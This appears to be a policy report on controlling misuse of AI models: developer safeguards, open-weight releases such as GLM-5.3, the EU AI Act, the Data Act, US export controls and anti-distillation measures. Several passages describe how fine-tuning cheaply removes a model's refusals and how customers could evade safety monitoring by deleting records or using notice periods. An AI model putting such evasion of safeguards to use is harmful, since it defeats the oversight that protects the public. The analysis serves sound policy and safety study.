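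OpenAI lets customers share relevant content when they appeal against a decision. A hospital may refuse because the law forbids it to disclose patient records, though its refusal might look suspicious because an honest company will often want to share. The contract could name an independent reviewer, such as an auditor already cleared to see the customer's data, to read the flagged conversations if the customer's management came under suspicion.

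Notice periods also help dishonest customers. According to Abdullahi, customers on Anthropic's own platform have seven calendar days to respond to a Safety Case. A criminal could use that time to finish an attack if the real-time filters did not stop it. Safety Retention would give OpenAI's reviewers the content they need, but OpenAI first has to notify the customer, who can stop or move elsewhere before it collects any evidence.

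The customer also controls the storage and could delete the records before the software scans them. Anthropic would probably notice if it compared the number of stored conversations with the number of requests it had billed, but it would not learn what the missing conversations contained. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is therefore a reasonable arrangement for a large bank with its own compliance department and a regulator, but a poor one for a company that nobody else supervises.

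### Verified users and restricted models

Developers can also decide in advance who may use a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic sells Fable to the public but limits Mythos, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, to approved partners. In June, the partners were the US government, approved biology researchers and members of Project Glasswing, through which companies test Anthropic's models against their own systems. By September, they were vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

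Claude Opus 4.7 automatically blocks requests that suggest prohibited or high-risk hacking. Organisations whose legitimate work may trigger these blocks can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic presents in *Claude Security is now in public beta* as a way to keep advanced abilities available to defenders. OpenAI requires organisations to register before they use its models with the strongest hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

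Suppose a hospital hires a security company to test its security by trying to break into its network. The company might ask a model how an attacker could exploit a flaw in the hospital's booking system. A filter that checks only the text cannot reliably distinguish this request from a criminal's. The developer can allow the request if it knows that the company does this work with its clients' permission.

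Developers still need to monitor customers they have verified. A developer checks the company when it joins, but an employee who misuses the model may arrive a year later. A verified account is also more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this, since its temporary zero-retention option covers Fable but not Mythos.

Restricted access also excludes people with good reasons to use the models. A freelance researcher who finds flaws in medical devices may not work for a company that the developer can check, and a small clinic may not know that it can apply. Looser rules would help them, but distillers have already exploited Anthropic's special access for security researchers.

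### Open weights and unwilling operators

Someone who downloads a model's weights can avoid all of these controls by leaving out the filter, keeping no logs and retraining the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

A willing operator, such as a hospital with a downloaded model, can still filter requests, keep logs and have its security staff look for suspicious patterns. But the developer may have told it little about how the model behaves. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 75.2% had safety information on their description pages, but this often consisted of general warnings that didn't explain how the developer had tested the safeguards or when they had failed.

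Experiments suggest that a model's learned refusals are easy to undo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a little extra training, which cost less than a dollar. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless material could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The hospital should therefore test its model's refusals again after fine-tuning it on discharge letters.

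Researchers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two such methods and found that small changes to the test could make the protection fail. A safeguard that passes its inventors' tests may therefore still fail against a determined attacker.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out material about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked much of this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, but they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because a model needs many of the same skills to write and repair ordinary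 software.

### Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai encountered this problem when it trained GLM-5.3 to be a stronger programmer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model solved 84.5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, in Z.ai's own evaluation, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's 24.4% but well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but its skill at exploiting them improved more than the company had intended.

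Z.ai announced the model in August 2026 and sold access to it, but held back the weights for a planned two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. During that time, Z.ai could still monitor how customers used the model and close their accounts. After it published the weights on about 25 August, it could not monitor or cut off anyone running a downloaded copy.

The delay was useful if the partners found flaws in widely used software and had them fixed before criminals could use the same model to find them. Two weeks is a short time for this, because a software company has to write and test a fix, and a hospital then has to install it without interrupting care. Some hospital equipment runs old software that only the manufacturer can update, so it can remain vulnerable for years.

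The review would have offered more protection if a bad result could have stopped the release. Z.ai announced its approximate release date in advance, which suggests that it already expected to publish. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic hold the weights of their strongest models and can keep restricting access for as long as they like.

### Whether to publish weights with strong hacking skills

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open-weight models nearly as good at hacking as the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI competes with free models, so it has a commercial reason to discourage them. But his concern is reasonable, since a developer cannot recall published weights.

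Tests of another open-weight model gave a more reassuring result. In July, the UK and US government AI safety institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, whereas the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards switched off. This is good evidence that Kimi K3 was much less dangerous than those models, but we can infer little from it about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's evaluation, against 32.2% for Kimi K3.

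Criminals who download a model's weights don't have to keep evading its developer's filters and account closures, as they would with a closed model. Supporters of publication can argue that open weights still add less danger than they seem to, because criminals already reach closed models through stolen keys and false accounts, and this is partly right.

Defenders also benefit from open weights. A hospital can check its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company or applying for verified access. Independent researchers can study how the model finds weaknesses, and a utility that cannot accept Anthropic's retention terms can use an open model instead. Organisations that can repair the flaws they find benefit most. If a hospital has a ten-year-old scanner that nobody can update, the same model may help attackers more than it helps the hospital.

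A longer delay would give defenders more time. It is easier to justify as a model's abilities approach those of the best closed models, because nobody can reverse a harmful release. The value of a delay depends on what other developers do. If Z.ai holds back a model for six months and a competitor publishes an equally capable one after two, defenders gain only two months.

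## Public law that limits private terms

Z.ai chose the terms for GLM-5.3 and the date for publishing its weights. A government can overrule such choices and add duties that no licence mentions. The wording of the licence sometimes determines which duties apply.

### Which licences count as open source in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission puts a model in this class if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act places most duties on the provider, normally the developer, who has to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

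Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, by the London law firm Slaughter and May, quotes the conditions. The licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission interpreted these conditions in its July 2025 guidelines. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

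A licence that withholds any of the four rights does not qualify. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include research-only limits, restrictions that start above a certain number of users, and a requirement to buy a separate commercial licence. A licence may require users to credit the developer, and it may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. The Commission is more lenient on use restrictions than the Open Source Definition, which allows no limits on fields of use.

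| Licence | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | Yes | Grants all four rights |
| Responsible AI Licences | Perhaps | Depends on whether each ban is a proportionate safety measure |
| Kimi K2 | Probably | The display duty resembles a duty to give credit |
| GLM-5.3 | Probably not | The largest hosts must pass a review before commercial use |
| Kimi K3 | No | Most hosts need a separate agreement |
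| Llama 4 | No | User threshold, and no rights for EU companies |
| Devstral 2 | No | Larger companies need a commercial licence |

GLM-5.3 is the hardest case. Z.ai could argue that its security review is a safety measure, but the review requirement depends on a host's revenue, not on how the host uses the model.

A developer that loses the exemption must do some paperwork. This can benefit customers, because a company that builds on a gated model is entitled to documentation that the developer of an MIT-licensed model does not have to share.

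The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, according to a copy of the guidelines on the trade site PPC Land (2025). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate others. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to keep them safe and secure, even if the models are open source. The Act also requires providers to test the models against attacks and report serious incidents.

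A common estimate of the computation used in training is six calculations per weight per token. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of the threshold. Larger open-weight models may well exceed it.

The duties for the most capable models are poorly suited to open weights. A developer can test a model before publishing its weights, but afterwards it learns of an incident only if somebody reports it. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly accounts for this by requiring signatories to guard a model's weights against theft only until they publish them.

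### When a customer becomes the provider

When a hospital fine-tunes a model, the developer's documentation no longer fully describes it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the hospital takes on a provider's duties only if its modification is significant, meaning that it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the hospital cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. A hospital that exceeds the threshold has to document only its modification.

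For DeepSeek V3, the threshold is about 4.9 trillion tokens of further training. A hospital group that produces 2,000 summaries a day, each with 6,500 tokens of records and text, would need about a thousand years to collect that much.

By contrast, Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5 used about three times the computing power Moonshot used to train it, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor sells the result in the EU, it is the provider of a new model under the guidelines, regardless of the terms on derivative works in Moonshot's licence.

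Computing power is easy to check, but it measures effort rather than danger. Training a model to stop refusing requests can cost less than a dollar. Someone who did this to an open-weight model would be far below the threshold and so would not become its provider, even though the change might matter more to the public than all of Cursor's work.

The Act has a separate test for systems built on a model. A hospital that uses a summarising tool to triage emergency patients has given it a purpose that the Act classes as high-risk. The hospital then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on much heavier duties, even if it has not changed the model's weights.

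Developers can also try to exclude their models from the EU market. Under the guidelines, if a developer does this clearly, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider. Llama 4's exclusion covers EU companies but not end users, so Meta probably remains the provider.

### Leaving a cloud that has the only copy

The EU's Data Act limits contract terms that make it hard to leave a cloud provider. Since September 2025, customers have had a right to move to another provider or to their own servers. A contract can demand at most two months' notice. The old provider normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. It can charge no more than its costs for the switch, and nothing from 12 January 2027.

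The ban covers a small part of the cost of switching. At nine cents per gigabyte, moving a terabyte of records costs $90, whereas testing a replacement model could cost the hospital $32,000 in doctors' time. The Act's definition of switching charges also excludes penalties for ending a contract early, so a hospital that has reserved a year of capacity may still have to pay for the remaining months.

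The customer's right to move covers exportable data and any digital assets that the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the old provider. Exportable data is what the customer put into the service and what its use of the service generated, except for other companies' trade secrets and intellectual property. A hospital can therefore take its prompts, summaries and fine-tuning examples.

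When the hospital switches clouds, it cannot take a closed model with it, because its right to use the model comes from the contract it is ending. If only one cloud offers that model, the hospital can move its data but cannot use the model on the new cloud. The Act does not require a developer to offer its model on other clouds.

A fine-tuned model is a harder case. If the hospital fine-tuned a closed model, its data shaped the changes, but the host can refuse to hand over the resulting weights because they contain the developer's secrets. If it fine-tuned an MIT-licensed model on rented machines, it has a strong argument for taking the result because its right to use the weights comes from the developer's public licence. The right to switch is therefore most useful to customers who chose open weights.

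### American export controls on weights

American export law began treating model weights as a controlled item in their own right in January 2025. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The bureau argued that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. It placed no new restrictions on API access, because its strategy depended on where the weights were stored.

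The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The bureau did not think any existing model had reached that level. For most destinations outside a list of 18 friendly countries and territories, officials would refuse licences by default. The control also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on American chips.

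Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model whose training had used less computing power than the strongest published one. If a Chinese developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, an American company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations without needing a licence. Foreign developers could therefore loosen the American controls by publishing their models. The exemption for closed models made some sense, since there is little point in restricting a model when an equally strong one is free, but the number of calculations is an imperfect measure of strength.

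The control never took practical effect because the bureau announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The text stayed in the regulations, however, and on 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule that formally rescinds it, including the controls on weights, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November as the new rule's expected effective date.

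The government can still restrict models without a general rule on weights. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes the June order to Anthropic as an unpublished letter. It required an export licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". The government published neither letter in its official register, so a customer abroad could not have read the order that overrode its contract.

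The legal basis for controlling access is open to challenge. The November rule restricts foreign data centres that rent advanced American chips to Chinese companies. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, points out that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that Congress has not passed a bill to extend the bureau's authority. The same objection could apply to a letter that treats answering a foreigner's prompts as an export. The order covered Fable 5 for under three weeks, which left little time for a court to rule.

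The government can also use chip exports to control weights that it does not regulate directly. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a company that rents out exported AI chips may have to promise that weights trained on them will not go to undisclosed users without the bureau's approval.

The November rule also affects on-site systems, because it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, where Petrobras is considering Claude in an AI Factory. No licence is needed under the rule if the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports the shipment. Amazon could probably use this exception, since it keeps control of the equipment in an AI Factory. A Brazilian company that bought the same chips to run sealed weights itself could not use it.

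### Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

In 2026 American officials also considered restricting imported weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) relays an Axios report that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on them.

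The Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it. The case of Z.ai suggests that a listing does not stop American companies from using a developer's models without a licence. Just Security reports that the bureau listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, in January 2025. Americans have continued to download its GLM models, and NVIDIA offers one in its software catalogue. SiliconANGLE, however, writes that a listing would effectively have banned American companies from using the developers' models without a licence.

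A listing can still prevent a host from complying with a licence. An American host large enough to need Z.ai's security review for GLM-5.3 might have to send the company technical details of its systems. That could count as exporting technology to a listed company, which requires a government licence. Without one, the host might be unable to meet Z.ai's condition lawfully, though a smaller host that doesn't need the review could keep hosting the model.

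Sanctions that forbid all dealings would go further, though they would reach Moonshot's contracts with hosts more easily than free downloads of its weights. The emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions bars the president from restricting the exchange of "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied on this exception to block an order against the video app TikTok. Weights are harder to classify than videos because they are also the working part of a program.

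Anthropic and Nvidia both oppose blanket bans on open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated a ban. He wants the government to control exports of powerful chips, prevent large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. Nvidia asks regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse.

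Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models. Anthropic competes with those models, and every measure Amodei prefers would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. A required test could amount to a ban for any model that failed it. Still, a test is a better policy than a ban based on nationality, because it would also catch a dangerous American model and leave harmless Chinese ones alone.

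The US had not adopted a general ban on Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation and was relying on narrower steps such as restrictions on public purchasing. Under such a restriction, a federal hospital could have to stop using Kimi K3 while a private hospital could keep using it.

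### Measures against distillation

Developers can forbid distillation only to people who accept their terms, so they have asked the government for help. In April, the White House promised to act, as Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reported. House Republicans proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the same month. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a draft that would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly extract answers, and to consider adding them to the Entity List or sanctioning them. The draft also encourages a centre where developers could share evidence.

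The bill had not become law by mid-November. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese summary from July, reports that the House had passed it and that a White House memorandum had named foreign distillation a threat to national security. But on 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still calling on the federal government to pass the bill. Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes a separate bipartisan proposal that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on preventing distillation. That guidance would be only advice, as is the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI.

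Just Security proposes first putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If they continued, the president would bar American cloud companies from renting them computers for training, and finally block all dealings with them. The list is a practical place to start because the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens national security, not evidence that would satisfy a criminal court. But listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths.

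In 2025 a policy expert cited by Just Security asked Congress to make it a crime to distil a model intentionally in breach of its terms of service. Private companies would then define the offence through their terms. Because those terms differ, a hospital that trained its own summarising model on an API's answers might commit a crime with one supplier but not with another. A law aimed at false accounts and stolen keys would cover most of the alleged distillation campaigns without this problem.

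### Controlling weights after publication

A state, like a developer, cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. If a government persuaded people to delete 99% of the copies from GLM-5.3's first 94,403 downloads, about 940 would remain, and any one of them would be enough to spread the model again.

American export controls on encryption also suggest that such controls fail. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. The program PGP spread abroad after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated its author, Phil Zimmermann, for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

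Unlike encryption software, large models need expensive hardware. According to Interconnected, Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. A server with eight GPUs of 192 gigabytes each has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little to hold them. Most people must therefore use a hosted copy, and a government can give orders to hosts in its territory and restrict the supply of chips to hosts elsewhere. These controls work much less well on a model with 30 billion weights, which runs on a single GPU, or on a larger model that volunteers have compressed.

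A government has more control over models that nobody has published yet. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the draft's criteria for covered models include 10²⁶ training calculations, two trillion weights or more, and a place among the world's top ten. The restrictions would not cover access through an API. If meeting the weight threshold is enough by itself, a successor to Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen model would need permission before its weights could leave the country.

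Part of the Chinese scheme applied at once. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries decide on the final text. Licensing Chinese technology abroad is one of the activities that require registration, and Moonshot's agreements with American hosts seem to qualify. A developer that posts its weights on Hugging Face under an MIT licence may also be licensing them to everyone abroad, but the draft does not make clear what counts as exporting a model.
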